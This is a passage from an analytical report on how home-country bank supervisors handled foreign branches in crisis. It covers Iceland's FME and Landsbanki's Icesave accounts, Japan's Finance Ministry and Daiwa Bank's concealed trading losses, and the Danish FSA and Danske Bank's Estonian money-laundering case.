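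The FME was timid partly because the law limited its powers. It could not take over a failing bank. In 2006 an official working group proposed giving it that power, but the government did not put the proposal before parliament until the night of 6 October 2008. Icelandic law also left supervisors little discretion, and the banks employed lawyers who knew the limits of that discretion.

The authorities still had powers they didn't use. EU law allowed Iceland to set stricter limits on large loans than the European minimum. The Special Investigation Commission thought the authorities could have demanded more capital from banks that took deposits in foreign branches, or made them keep larger reserves against those deposits. In March 2008 the central bank decided to reduce the reserves instead. The FME's rules on capital were also generous. Flannery found that from 2005 it let banks count a type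 of debt as up to 33% of their core capital, while other Nordic countries allowed no more than 15%.

The Commission's files contain no evidence that any Icelandic authority assessed the risks of Icesave before 2008 or reacted to its growth in 2007. The central bank's governors testified that they had not realised until well into 2008 that some of the money was going to Iceland, although the Bank of England had raised that possibility with them in March.

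### The attempt to move Icesave to Britain

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the host supervisor in London, had given up one of the few powers it had under the passport. Under a concession valid until 2011, it left the branch's liquidity to the parent bank and the FME.

The British began to regret this in early 2008. The run on the British lender Northern Rock had made savers nervous, and newspapers were asking whether Iceland's banks were next. Between 10 February and 22 April, savers withdrew almost £1 billion from Icesave, about a fifth of its deposits. On 14 March the FSA told Landsbanki that the concession should end, and the two discussed moving the accounts to Heritable. Heritable was a British company, so the British deposit guarantee would then cover the savers. But Heritable would need assets to match what it owed them, which meant moving about 20% of Landsbanki's assets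 to Britain.

On 4 April Landsbanki told the FSA that it wanted to make the move and that the matter was urgent. After withdrawals slowed, Landsbanki told the FSA on 24 April that the move was part of its medium or longer-term strategy, and the FSA accepted this. On 29 May the FSA cancelled the concession and ordered Landsbanki to keep a reserve at the Bank of England equal to 5% of its instant-access deposits. It did not restrict how Landsbanki used the rest. Nobody told the governors of Iceland's central bank that the plan had changed, and they believed the move was under way until they asked about it on 14 July.

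On 8 July the FSA sent Landsbanki a record of what it thought they had agreed. Landsbanki would move the accounts by the end of the year, keep deposits below £5 billion until then and stay out of the best-rate tables. A week later Landsbanki rejected the limit on deposits and insisted on setting its own interest rates. The FSA threatened to use its formal powers and doubled the required reserve to 10%. Landsbanki gave way in principle on 28 July.

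The FME now became more involved and complained to the FSA that Landsbanki had been given too little notice. Its director general, Jónas Fr. Jónsson, told other Icelandic officials on 31 July that the FME doubted whether the £5 billion limit complied with European law and had asked for some leeway. A central bank official at the same meeting thought the FSA was helping Iceland, because the limit also capped what the guarantee fund might have to pay.

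The talks in August were mainly about which assets Heritable would receive. Landsbanki proposed to transfer the deposits first and have Heritable lend the money back to it, which required an exemption from the British limits on lending to a parent. The savers would have gained a British guarantee while their money stayed in Landsbanki. The FSA refused on 5 August.

The same day, Landsbanki's chief executives proposed a way around the rule to the Icelandic central bank. Heritable would deposit £2.5 billion with the central bank, which would lend the same amount to Landsbanki without announcing it. The central bank's staff calculated that the loan would be almost a third of Iceland's annual output and twice Landsbanki's market value, and the governors did not agree to it. The Special Investigation Commission thought the request should have prompted the governors to investigate whether Landsbanki's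 loans were sound, but they did not.

The FME wrote to the FSA on 11 August to ask for talks about a temporary exemption, and again on 20 August to say the matter was urgent. Between the two letters, the FSA told Landsbanki to raise its reserve to 20%, stop advertising the instant-access accounts and plan to halve the deposits in them by the end of the year. The FSA rejected the FME's request on 27 August because it thought Landsbanki's liquidity was poor.

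Landsbanki also objected because covenants in its loan agreements could allow lenders to demand early repayment if it moved too many assets out of the parent bank. It said it could safely move no more than 10% of its assets in a year. It sent the FSA a legal opinion that the FSA had no power to force it to move the accounts. The FSA replied in September that it was only supervising liquidity, as European law allowed, and was not forcing a move.

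Landsbanki asked Iceland's business minister for help, and on 2 September he and Jón Sigurðsson, the chairman of the FME, took the bank's case to Alistair Darling, the British finance minister. One of Landsbanki's chief executives later testified that the FSA kept mentioning political pressure in Britain, so it seemed time to apply some from Iceland. The FME's chairman did much of the talking, asked for more time and said that the banks had passed rigorous stress tests. Darling asked where to send the bill if Britain had to repay the savers. Three days later a Treasury official told the Icelandic ambassador that the visitors had not seemed to understand how serious the matter was.

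The Commission saw that the delegation was asking Britain to accept a subsidiary that might be £2.5 billion short of assets, with any loss falling on the British. On 8 September Landsbanki offered to move the assets in two stages, but this would still have left a gap between them, and the FSA rejected the offer. On 19 September Landsbanki asked the FME for help with the FSA, and the FME wrote that day to the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, asking to be consulted before the FSA made any more demands.

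On 29 September the Icelandic government announced that it would take over 75% of Glitnir, another of the three banks. This hurt Landsbanki because it held a large block of Glitnir shares as security for a loan, and savers began to empty their Icesave accounts. The FSA formally imposed its requirements on 3 October. Savers withdrew £318 million over the weekend. Sants told Landsbanki on Sunday evening that the London branch was out of money and needed £200 million by the morning, with another £53 million for Heritable. The chief executives were now willing to move 20% of the assets and risk breaking the covenants. On Monday they asked the central bank for foreign currency, but it had just lent €500 million to Kaupthing, the third bank, and refused. The branch closed that evening.

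The move failed mainly because Landsbanki could not give up the savings, which it had used to replace other funding, and it apparently had too few good assets to offer in exchange. A central bank official testified that Sigurjón Árnason, one of Landsbanki's chief executives, had admitted in June that the British would not accept its loans. The official took this to mean that nobody would, "except perhaps the Icelandic FME". This is one person's recollection after the collapse, and the FSA never finished assessing the loans. Landsbanki could still have taken smaller steps, such as opening new accounts at Heritable from early 2008, and the Commission was surprised that it had not.

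The British also had few options. A law passed that year let the Treasury transfer a failing bank's deposits to another bank, as it did with the mortgage lender Bradford & Bingley. According to the FSA, the law applied only to British companies, so it could not be used for a branch of a foreign bank.

### The late opening in the Netherlands

Landsbanki launched Icesave in the Netherlands on 29 May 2008, the day the FSA cancelled the bank's liquidity concession. Landsbanki had told the FME in September 2007 that its Amsterdam branch would start taking such deposits, and the FME had passed the notice to the Dutch central bank, DNB, eleven days later. EU law allowed a home authority to withhold a notice of this kind if it doubted the bank's finances or organisation. By the time of the launch, the run in London had shown how quickly depositors could withdraw money from Icesave. Nobody stopped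 the launch, although a group of senior Icelandic officials discussed it that day and noted that it would add to the guarantee fund's obligations.

Unlike British law, Dutch law did not restrict a subsidiary's lending to its parent, so Landsbanki had little to lose by using one. Its board approved a subsidiary in May, but Árnason later said the bank had started the process too late. Six days before the launch, DNB let the branch join the Dutch guarantee scheme, which would cover the difference between the Icelandic guarantee and the higher Dutch one. This made the branch safer for savers, and so more attractive.

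Icesave offered 5% interest and attracted 47,000 customers and more than €500 million in about six weeks. Deposits kept growing even after the head of the Dutch bank Rabobank said on television in July that Landsbanki would probably go bankrupt and that its Dutch savers would probably never get their money back.

DNB met Landsbanki and the FME on 14 August and said it would not tolerate any further increase. The FME replied by e-mail the next day that it knew of no arguments that could justify such a restriction. It added that Landsbanki's business was "healthy" and its capital levels were "strong". Jónsson and the official who wrote the e-mail later said they had relied on Landsbanki's results for the first half of the year.

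DNB worried more about Iceland than about those results. It doubted that the country's central bank could support Landsbanki or that the state would back the guarantee fund. The FME official testified that such doubts gave DNB no legal ground for stopping the deposits. Jónsson and the head of DNB, Nout Wellink, did not agree to look for ways to slow the growth until 2 September. Jónsson then pressed Landsbanki to stop advertising, and it did. Even so, deposits rose from €1.2 billion in the second half of August to more than €1.5 billion on 10 September.

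Landsbanki then offered to give DNB securities as an extra reserve, but maintained that DNB had no power to stop it taking deposits. The FME forwarded the offer on 24 September, and DNB considered it progress but not a solution. Most of the Dutch savings had arrived after the FSA first asked for a limit in Britain.

### Public assurances and private warnings

Icelandic officials sounded much more confident in public than in private. On 3 March 2008 Oddsson told Britain's Channel 4 that the banks were very sound and that the state could afford to cover their deposits if it wished. Four weeks later, during the run in London, he told ministers that Landsbanki could survive only six more days of such withdrawals. In July another central bank official warned the FME that taking responsibility for the deposit guarantees could bankrupt the treasury.

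In June, Landsbanki's own magazine published an interview in which the FME's chairman, Sigurðsson, went further than most supervisors would and called the finances of the Icelandic banks "basically sound". On 3 October the business minister said on Icelandic television that deposits were safe, and the prime minister, Geir Haarde, said the same of deposits in Iceland. The government later guaranteed domestic deposits in full, but it promised Britain only that it would help the guarantee fund raise the money for the minimum payment.

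Fear of a run explains some of this. The top official at the finance ministry warned colleagues in July that a public debate about the guarantee fund could bring down the banks. An honest answer from Oddsson in March might well have done the same. But the Special Investigation Commission found little sign of urgent work behind the scenes. No one was put in charge of moving the accounts, and ministers and officials told the Commission that it had been another authority's job. Jännäri was less critical of the FME and the central bank, which had been asking the ministries since late 2007 what the government would do in a crisis, without getting a clear answer.

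### Negligence, incapacity and protection

The Special Investigation Commission found that seven office-holders had been negligent: the prime minister, the ministers of finance and business affairs, the three governors of the central bank and the director general of the FME. Parliament prosecuted only Haarde, the former prime minister. In 2012 a special court acquitted him of failing to ensure that Icesave moved to a subsidiary, but convicted him of not holding cabinet meetings on the danger to the banks. It imposed no punishment.

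The evidence suggests that the FME's failures before 2008 were mostly due to incapacity. It was too small to work out who owned and owed what, and it had no time to check on site whether the banks' liquidity reports were accurate. One bank may have deliberately submitted misleading figures. A foreign-owned bank could probably have exploited the same weaknesses. National pride made them worse, since governments and opposition leaders supported the banks' growth and the media treated bankers as heroes. Jännäri doubted that the FME could have stopped the expansion even if it had tried.

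Incapacity is a much weaker explanation for the FME's conduct in the summer of 2008. The FME had enough staff to write to regulators in London and Amsterdam, and its letters supported Landsbanki. The Commission concluded that in its dealings with the FSA, the FME "first and foremost presented and supported Landsbanki's viewpoint", and found no record of the FME proposing its own solution. Two of the FME's main interventions, the London meeting and the letter of 19 September, followed requests from the bank. Several foreign supervisors told Jännäri that the Icelandic authorities had been protective of their banks and had played down others' concerns. The FME and the central bank called this criticism unfair.

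They had some grounds for complaint. The FSA and DNB had their own savers to protect, and possibly banks too. Oddsson told ministers in May that the Bank of England was annoyed by the high interest rates Icelandic banks were offering. The FME also had a reason to want the FSA to go slowly, because a sudden demand for assets or cash could have caused the failure everyone feared. The Icelandic authorities also sometimes restrained the banks. In January 2008, they urged Kaupthing to drop its purchase of a Dutch bank, which would have almost doubled Kaupthing's size, and it did.

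The FME was not simply defending Iceland's finances either. Moving Icesave to Britain would have relieved the guarantee fund, as its chairman told the prime minister in September. Icelandic officials wanted the move, but on terms that let Landsbanki keep the money. They were probably protecting the bank because they believed the country could not survive its failure, so it is very hard to separate protection from fear of a collapse. An Icelandic bank with foreign owners might have received the same help if it had been as large. The motive made little difference to savers abroad, since the supervisor they depended on was arguing for their money to stay at risk.

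### Who paid in the end

On 8 October 2008 the British government froze Landsbanki's assets in Britain, along with some belonging to the Icelandic authorities. Its use of the Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 caused lasting anger in Iceland. Jännäri notes that the order relied on the act's provisions on harm to the British economy, not those on terrorism. Britain lifted the order in June 2009.

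The British and Dutch guarantee schemes repaid the savers with their governments' support, and the two governments then asked Iceland to reimburse the guaranteed minimum. Iceland accepted this in principle in November 2008, while EU countries were holding up approval of the IMF loan it urgently needed. Iceland's president twice refused to sign repayment legislation, which sent it to a referendum each time. About 93% of voters rejected the first agreement in March 2010, and about 60% rejected a cheaper one in April 2011.

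The body that monitors whether Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway follow European Economic Area rules then took Iceland to the EFTA Court. Iceland won on 28 January 2013. The court held that the European directive required a state to set up a guarantee scheme and make sure it worked properly, but did not require the state to pay if a systemic crisis overwhelmed the scheme.

The other issue was discrimination. Iceland had moved domestic deposits into new banks, where customers could still use them, but had left the foreign branches' deposits in the old banks. The court found no breach of the directive, because the directive's ban on discrimination covered payments by the guarantee scheme, and the scheme had paid nothing to domestic savers either. The court did not decide whether moving the domestic deposits was lawful, because the monitoring body had not challenged it.

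Britain and the Netherlands got their money back from the remains of Landsbanki instead. The emergency law of October 2008 had put depositors, both at home and abroad, ahead of other creditors. The schemes had taken over the savers' claims, so they shared that priority. The old bank eventually paid all the priority claims from its assets, making the last payment in January 2016, more than seven years after the branch closed. Bondholders and other ordinary creditors recovered only a small part of what they had lent.

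## Japan: the Finance Ministry and Daiwa Bank's hidden losses

In the summer of 1995 Japan's Ministry of Finance, which then supervised the country's banks, left American officials unaware of large losses at Daiwa Bank, based in Osaka. Daiwa's president told the ministry on 8 August that a trader in New York had confessed to secretly losing about $1.1 billion. The American regulators responsible for the New York branch found out on 18 September, when Daiwa told them. In the Icelandic case, British and Dutch officials already knew a good deal about Landsbanki's problems when Iceland's supervisor argued the bank's case to them.

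A home supervisor can easily protect a bank by keeping bad news from the host supervisor, which cannot act on a loss it does not know about. Withholding the news requires no action, whereas waiving a rule is a decision that somebody can later question.

### How the losses stayed hidden

Toshihide Iguchi traded American government bonds at Daiwa's New York branch and also ran its custody department, which held securities belonging to the bank and its customers. When his trades lost money, he sold securities from custody to cover the losses and falsified the records to hide the sales. This went on from 1984 until mid-1995, according to his written confession, which the Federal Reserve (1995) summarised in its charges against Daiwa.

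The branch kept the securities at another bank, Bankers Trust, so an auditor could have exposed Iguchi by asking Bankers Trust directly for a statement. Instead, the branch's own inspectors, Daiwa's internal auditors and the outside accountants all relied on statements that had passed through Iguchi's department, where he could forge them. When shareholders sued Daiwa's directors, the Osaka District Court treated this as the decisive failure of control. Yamada's *The Daiwa Bank Case (1999)* summarizes the judgment in English, with a commentary.

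American examiners criticised the branch's controls in November 1992 and again in November 1993. During the first examination, managers moved traders to a different office to mislead the examiners. In 1993 they told the Federal Reserve that trading and custody were now separate, although Iguchi was still involved in both. Alan Greenspan, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, later admitted to the Senate that examiners had missed "some clues", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan Admits Missing Daiwa ‘Clues’*. American supervisors failed to find the losses for eleven years, and the Japanese ministry played no part in that failure.

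### Eight weeks in 1995

Akira Fujita, Daiwa's president, received Iguchi's confession on 24 July 1995. Fujita sent the head of the international division to New York, where he confirmed between 28 and 30 July that Iguchi had sold the securities and that the loss was about $1.1 billion. Fujita put a small team in charge and planned to write off the whole loss in the accounts for the half-year ending in September. He decided to tell the ministry but not the Americans.

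American rules gave a foreign bank 30 days to report a suspected crime in writing, and required an immediate telephone call in urgent cases. Daiwa let the written deadline pass in late August, and its managers did not contact American lawyers until 25 August. They also went on deceiving the regulators. In mid-August they forged the Bankers Trust statement for July. At the end of the month they issued false orders to transfer $600 million of Treasury bills from the branch to the parent bank, and a week later they gave a false reason for the transfer.

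Daiwa also had Iguchi continue selling bonds after he confessed. In October it called this an emergency step to pay interest and keep him from fleeing, and denied a cover-up, Eisenhammer reported in The Independent. Four months later it pleaded guilty and admitted directing him to keep hiding the losses, according to the Deseret News' *Bank fined $340 million for hiding its trading scandal from regulators*. That reversal is a reason for caution about anything else Daiwa's managers said that autumn, including about the ministry.

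### What the ministry knew and what it advised

On 9 October the ministry admitted that Fujita had told Yoshimasa Nishimura, the head of its banking bureau, about the confession at a meeting on 8 August, 41 days before the Americans heard (Lloyd Parry, 1995, *Tokyo says it knew of losses at Daiwa scandal*). The ministry therefore knew about the confession for almost three-quarters of the time that Daiwa kept it secret. Daiwa's written deadline was still two weeks away when the two men met, so firm advice from Nishimura might have made the bank meet it.

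Ministry officials gave their explanation at news conferences covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Daiwa Scandal Gets Wider With New Disclosures* (1995). Nishimura said the figures were too hard to believe and that he thought Iguchi might be having a nervous breakdown. Kyosuke Shinozawa, the vice minister, said Nishimura had told Fujita to investigate and had been right to wait for the result before telling the Americans. He added that the duty to report was Daiwa's in any case.

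Nishimura also said that Fujita had told him he did not believe the letter. But by 8 August, more than a week had passed since Fujita's own executive confirmed the loss. Either Fujita kept this from Nishimura, or Nishimura later made the news sound less certain than it had been.

It is much less clear whether the ministry told Daiwa to keep quiet. Fujita said only that the ministry had not advised an immediate report to the Federal Reserve. The Osaka court found that he believed the ministry had given him a grace period until early October. When Masahiro Tsuda, the manager of the New York branch, pleaded guilty to conspiracy in April 1996, he said his superiors had asked him to conceal the loss until Daiwa had published its half-year results at the end of September, and that ministry officials had given similar instructions. His lawyer's statement, in American Banker's *Daiwa's N.Y. Chief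 Blames His Superiors, Japanese Ministry for Hiding*, suggests that Tsuda knew of the ministry's wishes only through his superiors.

Some later accounts treat the ministry's advice as established fact. The Irish Times' *Daiwa US head pleads guilty* reported that Daiwa had admitted waiting on the ministry's advice. Yamada writes in the commentary on the judgment that an official answered, "It's not a good time to open this up", and that the directors took this as permission. The court's findings do not include that quotation. The court found insufficient evidence that the ministry had directed or ordered Daiwa not to tell the Americans.

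Everyone involved had a reason to slant their account. Tsuda was hoping for a light sentence, the directors were defending themselves against a huge damages claim, and the ministry had its reputation to protect. The supposed deadline of late September or early October is also weak evidence, because it matches Fujita's own plan to include the loss in the September accounts. The ministry may have just gone along with Daiwa's timetable.

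The evidence supports a charge that the ministry acquiesced, but not that it gave an order. In Japan at that time, the difference was smaller than it sounds. Yamada describes a ministry so powerful that banks felt they had to follow its guidance, official or unofficial. A bank president who told the head of the banking bureau about a hidden loss, and was not told to report it to the Americans, could easily conclude that the ministry wanted him to wait. The court rejected this excuse, holding that directors have no discretion over whether to obey the law, including the law of a foreign country where the bank operates.

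### Fragile banks or slow officials

On the day the ministry made its admission, Daiwa's chairman, Sumio Abekawa, said the bank had wanted to avoid damaging international confidence in Japan's financial system after the collapse of the credit union Cosmo Credit Corporation in July, and of the Kizu Credit Union and Hyogo Bank, a regional bank, in August. The ministry closed Hyogo and suspended Kizu's business on the same day. Both had bad property loans, and they were two of the largest failures in Japanese banking in five decades, according to Coyle's *Two failures rock bank system in Japan*.

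That day was 30 August, three weeks after Fujita's visit to the ministry. The two failures can explain Nishimura's first response only if he saw them coming, which he may well have done as the country's chief bank regulator. They better explain why nobody spoke up in early September.

Nishimura acknowledged that the crises at other institutions might have influenced him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Clash of Cultures Inflates The Daiwa Bank Scandal*. He also recalled watching the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s and thinking that if the same happened in Japan, it would be better for institutions to fail at intervals, to avoid a panic. An official with that view would not have wanted a $1.1 billion scandal in August 1995.

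But he maintained that he had followed normal Japanese practice by asking the bank to investigate and report back. This simpler explanation has some merit. Toru Nakakita, an economist at Toyo University, told the newspaper that Japan's financial establishment assumed misconduct, even crime, should be dealt with within its own community. The newspaper judged that if the scandal had been confined to Japan, it would probably have ended in a few resignations and a private reprimand.

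Habit explains why Nishimura sent Fujita away to investigate, but it explains the next 41 days less well, since Daiwa's executive had needed only three days to confirm the loss. The ministry could have told the American regulators confidentially, without a public announcement. The Osaka court accepted that early publicity could have endangered Daiwa and the wider financial system, but thought that Daiwa should have told the American regulators as well as the ministry, without telling the public.

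American officials also wanted to avoid a Japanese banking crisis. That October the chairman of the House banking committee disclosed that the Federal Reserve had promised to give Japanese banks in the United States cash in exchange for their Treasury securities if a crisis arose. The Los Angeles Times' *Fed Would Aid Japanese Banks in U.S. if Crisis Arose* (1995) reported the arrangement as a sign of how fragile Washington thought those banks were.

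Fear of a panic is therefore a poor reason for keeping the news from the Federal Reserve, unless the ministry expected the Americans to act immediately and publicly. If it did, it was shielding Daiwa from American enforcement, even if it also hoped to protect other banks. Most likely the ministry stayed silent out of habit, and the banks' weakness gave Nishimura no reason to act differently. Lack of capacity explains little, because the ministry already had the information and needed only to pass it on.

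The case for home bias is weaker. The ministry preferred to settle every scandal in private, so it was not singling out foreigners when it did the same in this case. There was also no foreign bank with a similar secret to compare with Daiwa.

### Expulsion and the fine

On 2 October the Federal Reserve and New York State's banking department ordered the branch to cut its trading and pay for an outside investigation. Three days later Daiwa disclosed a separate $97 million loss from trading between 1984 and 1987 at Daiwa Bank Trust, its New York subsidiary. Managers had moved that loss to affiliates in the Cayman Islands.

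On 1 November federal and state regulators ordered Daiwa to end all its banking in the United States by 2 February 1996, and they announced the orders the next day. They cited the two months of concealment, the deception of examiners in 1992 and 1993, and the hidden losses at the subsidiary, but not the ministry's silence (FDIC, *Regulators Terminate the U.S. Operations of Daiwa Bank, Ltd. Japan*, 1995).

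Expulsion is a host country's strongest sanction, because the host can withdraw permission to operate without the home supervisor's help. The British officials who tried to move Icesave into a subsidiary could not threaten expulsion under the European passport. Expulsion was highly unusual even in the United States. Apart from BCCI, an international bank that collapsed in a fraud scandal in 1991, experts interviewed by The Spokesman-Review could not recall American authorities shutting down another foreign bank for supervisory reasons. Sumitomo, another Japanese bank, took over most of the business, paying $3.3 billion for loans and other transactions and $65 million for the rights to Daiwa's American operations, according to The Independent's *Daiwa makes its US withdrawal*.

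Prosecutors had charged Daiwa with 24 crimes. In February 1996 it pleaded guilty to 16 and paid $340 million, then the largest fine in an American criminal case. Conviction on every charge could have cost it $1.3 billion. Tsuda went to prison for two months. In 2000 the Osaka court ordered eleven current and former directors to pay a total of about $775 million in damages. The American orders against the bank remained in force until 2003, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulators Announce Termination of Enforcement Orders Against Daiwa Bank* (2003).

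In the autumn of 1995, foreign lenders charged other Japanese banks noticeably more for short-term dollars than they charged large banks from other countries, a surcharge traders called the Japan premium. Daiwa was only one cause, since lenders were also worried about that summer's failures and the bad property loans behind them. But if the ministry kept quiet to protect confidence in Japan's banks, the disclosure of its silence gave lenders another reason to doubt them.

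The ministry faced few immediate consequences. Within hours of the expulsion, it barred Daiwa from opening new offices abroad and told it to scale down its foreign lending, according to The Independent's *Tokyo joins US in punishing Daiwa*. Nishimura was still in his post when he defended that December's public bailout of failed housing lenders in parliament day after day, according to his Jiji Press obituary, *西村吉正氏死去* (2019). Japan took bank supervision away from the ministry only in 1998, after several more failures and scandals.

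### What the Americans still could not see

Ricki Helfer, who chaired the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told Congress that the Finance Ministry had conceded breaking the spirit of the Concordat, the agreement that divides bank supervision between home and host countries, and had promised procedures to prevent another such lapse (Helfer 1995, *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks*). American regulators told the Senate that they were tightening their own supervision of foreign banks. But the Concordat is not legally binding, and a host supervisor cannot check whether the home supervisor has passed on everything it knows.

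The subsidiary's $97 million loss shows that closer inspection might not have helped much. Daiwa Bank Trust was an American company supervised by the FDIC and New York State, whose examiners inspected it ten times between 1984 and 1994. They criticised its controls every time but never found the loss, which came to light only after Iguchi's confession brought in investigators. Helfer explained that bank examinations are not designed to detect fraud by managers who set out to defeat them.

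American authorities could inspect Daiwa's offices, prosecute its managers and expel it from the country, but they still depended on a confession that went first to Daiwa's head office in Osaka and then to the Finance Ministry in Tokyo. The fine and expulsion gave other foreign banks a strong reason to report losses promptly, but gave foreign finance ministries a much weaker one, because the penalties fell on the bank.

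## Denmark: Danske Bank's Estonian branch and the vote of Europe's regulators

Danske Bank is Denmark's largest bank. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the accounts of foreign customers at its Estonian branch, and much of it looked like laundered money. The Danish home supervisor and the Estonian host supervisor both had warnings from 2007 onwards. They shared what they heard, unlike Japan's Finance Ministry in the Daiwa case, but the business continued until 2015.

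In 2019 a panel at the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that checks the work of national bank supervisors, proposed a finding that the Danish and Estonian supervisors had both broken EU law. The EBA's board, which consists of the heads of the national supervisors, voted on the proposal. Thirteen members voted against it, including the heads of the two accused supervisors, and one voted for it.

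### How the money moved

Danske bought Sampo Bank of Finland, which had a subsidiary in Estonia, in early 2007 and turned the subsidiary into a branch in 2008. The Estonian bank already had about 3,500 non-resident customers (those from outside the three Baltic states), most of them from Russia and other former Soviet countries. Customers came and went quickly, so some 15,000 non-residents used the branch over the period. These figures come from an inquiry that Danske commissioned from a law firm. Denmark's financial supervisor, the Danish FSA (2019), repeats them in an account of its own conduct.

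Russia's central bank described the pattern in 2007. The customers, mostly resident in places such as the British Virgin Islands and Britain, received money from Russian shell companies and then sent roughly the same amount on to other accounts. No genuine trade in goods or services seemed to explain the payments from the shell companies. For payments in dollars, the branch depended on correspondent banks, which process foreign payments for other banks.

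The €200 billion is the total that non-resident customers received. The inquiry considered a large proportion of it suspicious, though news reports often describe the whole sum that way. In 2013 the non-resident business earned DKK 325 million (about €44 million), or 99% of the branch's profit before loan losses.

Head office saw little of this. Danske had decided not to connect the branch's computer systems to the group's, and many customer records were in Estonian or Russian, according to the *Danske Report* (2022), a copy of the inquiry's findings. Some staff were probably helping the customers. Danske reported 42 employees and agents to the Estonian authorities, and ten former employees were under arrest by the end of 2018.

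### Who had to check

The Danish FSA supervised Danske's capital, its liquidity and head office's management of the group. Controls against money laundering were an exception to home supervision, so the host supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, oversaw them at the Estonian branch. Unlike British officials with Icesave, it could inspect the branch and give it orders without asking the home supervisor.

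The law was less clear about which supervisor was responsible for the branch than the Danish FSA later made it sound. The Danish government's legal adviser concluded that the host was responsible, but acknowledged that the EU's Third Anti-Money Laundering Directive, which applied at the time, did not expressly divide the work. The adviser inferred the division from other evidence, such as the preparatory papers for the Danish law and the directive's rule on where a bank must report suspicions. The Fourth Directive, which Denmark put into effect in 2017, is more explicit. It makes the host responsible for the branch and the home supervisor responsible for the group's policies.

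The Danish FSA seems to have held its view sincerely, because it applied the same division of responsibility when the roles were reversed. As host supervisor of a large Danish branch of Nordea, then a Swedish bank, it checked the branch's money-laundering controls itself.

### The warnings

On 8 June 2007, a few months after the takeover, Russia's central bank warned both supervisors that the Estonian bank's clients were moving billions of roubles a month in transactions "of doubtful origin". *Supervisors ignored Russian warnings over money laundering at Danske* (Guarascio, 2019) quotes the letter from a leaked EBA document. The Danish FSA asked Danske's chief auditor and its head of legal affairs, who was also responsible for preventing money laundering, about the warning. Both said there was no problem, and the Danish FSA passed their answer on to Estonia.

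Finantsinspektsioon had inspected the Estonian bank that spring, found weak controls and ordered improvements. It returned in 2009 and concluded that the branch was managing the risks in line with the highest international standards.

By January 2012 Finantsinspektsioon was worried again, this time about the number of non-resident customers, and contacted the Danish FSA. The Danish FSA put the concern to Danske, found the first answer too vague and asked for more. Danske sent a detailed description of the branch's procedures. After reading it, the Danish FSA provisionally concluded that the procedures were satisfactory.

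In February 2013 the Russian central bank wrote to Finantsinspektsioon about suspicious transactions in 2011 and 2012 worth more than $3 billion. Finantsinspektsioon raised the matter with the Danish FSA in March. The Danish FSA asked Danske about it, and Danske referred the regulator to the description from the year before. Finantsinspektsioon examined material on the customers the Russian central bank had named, found no significant breaches and saw no need for immediate action. The Danish FSA suggested an inspection at this point and offered several times to take part.

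The most detailed warning came from Howard Wilkinson, the head of the branch's markets department, who told executives in Copenhagen about potential money laundering in December 2013. He did not contact either supervisor. Danske's internal auditors and a consulting firm confirmed serious deficiencies in early 2014, so some executives should have realised that the bank's assurances to the supervisors had been misleading. Danske said nothing to the Danish FSA until January 2015, and no Danish law required it to correct its earlier statements.

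Finantsinspektsioon finally uncovered the problem in 2014 through two inspections it carried out without the Danes. The branch's written procedures were adequate, but its staff were not following them. Finantsinspektsioon issued orders in 2015, and correspondent banks were also withdrawing. Danske had closed the non-resident department by January 2016.

### Why the Danish FSA did so little

The leaked EBA document concluded that neither authority had properly followed up the 2007 letter. The Danish FSA says it responded to every warning. The two accounts largely agree on the facts but differ on what counts as a response. In 2007, 2012 and 2013, the Danish FSA asked the bank whether its controls were sound and forwarded its answers. It also sent inspectors to the branch in 2009 and 2011, but to examine its loans.

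Home bias is not the obvious explanation. Estonia's supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, had no national champion to protect, but it too accepted the branch's controls in 2009 and 2013. Employees in Estonia were deceiving both supervisors. The Danish FSA also had only three or four people working on money laundering until mid-2017, for about 1,400 financial firms. At fewer than eight inspections a year, they would have needed more than 180 years to inspect every firm once, but they concentrated on the largest banks, especially Danske.

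A letter from November 2012 is more awkward for the Danish FSA. Danske wanted to open a branch in New York, and the Federal Reserve was concerned about orders that the Danish FSA had issued over money-laundering controls in Denmark. The Danish FSA relied on what Danske had told it and confirmed in the letter that the bank had complied with all the orders. It produced an English version for Danske to give to the Federal Reserve. At its next inspection, in 2015, it found that Danske had not complied with several of them.

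In the letter, a home supervisor vouched for its largest bank to a foreign authority without thorough checks, though the matter was unrelated to Estonia. The Danish FSA does not appear to have known that the information was wrong. When it found out, it reported Danske to the police, and in 2017 the bank accepted a fine of DKK 12.5 million.

### The 2018 decision and the Danish defence

The Danish FSA began a full investigation only in September 2017, after press reports had linked the branch to money-laundering schemes involving Russia, Moldova and Azerbaijan. It collected about 4,000 pages from Danske, and in May 2018 it issued eight orders and eight reprimands. It told the bank to add at least DKK 5 billion to its capital requirement, and doubled that amount in October. The May decision, *Danske Bank's management and governance in relation to the AML case*, covered only how Danske's leaders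 had managed the group and left compliance with the money-laundering rules to Estonia.

Critics asked why the Danish FSA had not reported Danske to the police or removed any of its managers. It replied that Danish courts rarely convicted anyone for mismanaging a bank and that it had no proof of deliberate deception. Prosecutors agreed about the mismanagement charge, although they later charged Danske under the money-laundering law. The Danish FSA had also chosen not to speak to Wilkinson before the decision, because contacting him would have revealed a confidential investigation. It already had his reports from the bank. When it contacted him later, he declined to talk.

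The chairman of the Danish FSA's governing board from 2016 to 2018 had been Danske's chief financial officer and the executive responsible for compliance. He took no part in the case and resigned on the day the FSA published its decision, in which it criticised his work at the bank. His recusal seems to have worked, though his appointment shows how closely connected a small country's supervisor and largest bank can be.

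The minister for business then asked the Danish FSA to explain itself. In its January 2019 account, the FSA blamed Danske for giving it inaccurate information, stressed that Estonia was responsible for the branch's controls, and called the Estonian inspections thorough. The following month the Danish business ministry released two letters from the supervisors' correspondence. Estonia's Finantsinspektsioon (2019) called the selection misleading, invited the Danes to publish everything, and referred to the Danish FSA's "independent full right" to inspect the branch.

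### The EBA's investigation

In September 2018 the European Commission asked the EBA to investigate both supervisors. It wanted to know whether Estonia's inspections had been thorough enough and what Denmark had done with the information it received, according to Financial Institutions News' *EBA investigates regulators over Danske Bank* (2019). EBA staff visited the Danish FSA in October and opened a formal investigation in February 2019.

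The procedure begins with EBA staff gathering the facts. A panel of the EBA's chair and six other board members, none from the countries under investigation, then decides whether to propose a finding that an authority has breached EU law. The full board votes on the proposal by simple majority. If it passes, the authority receives a recommendation on how to comply, not a fine.

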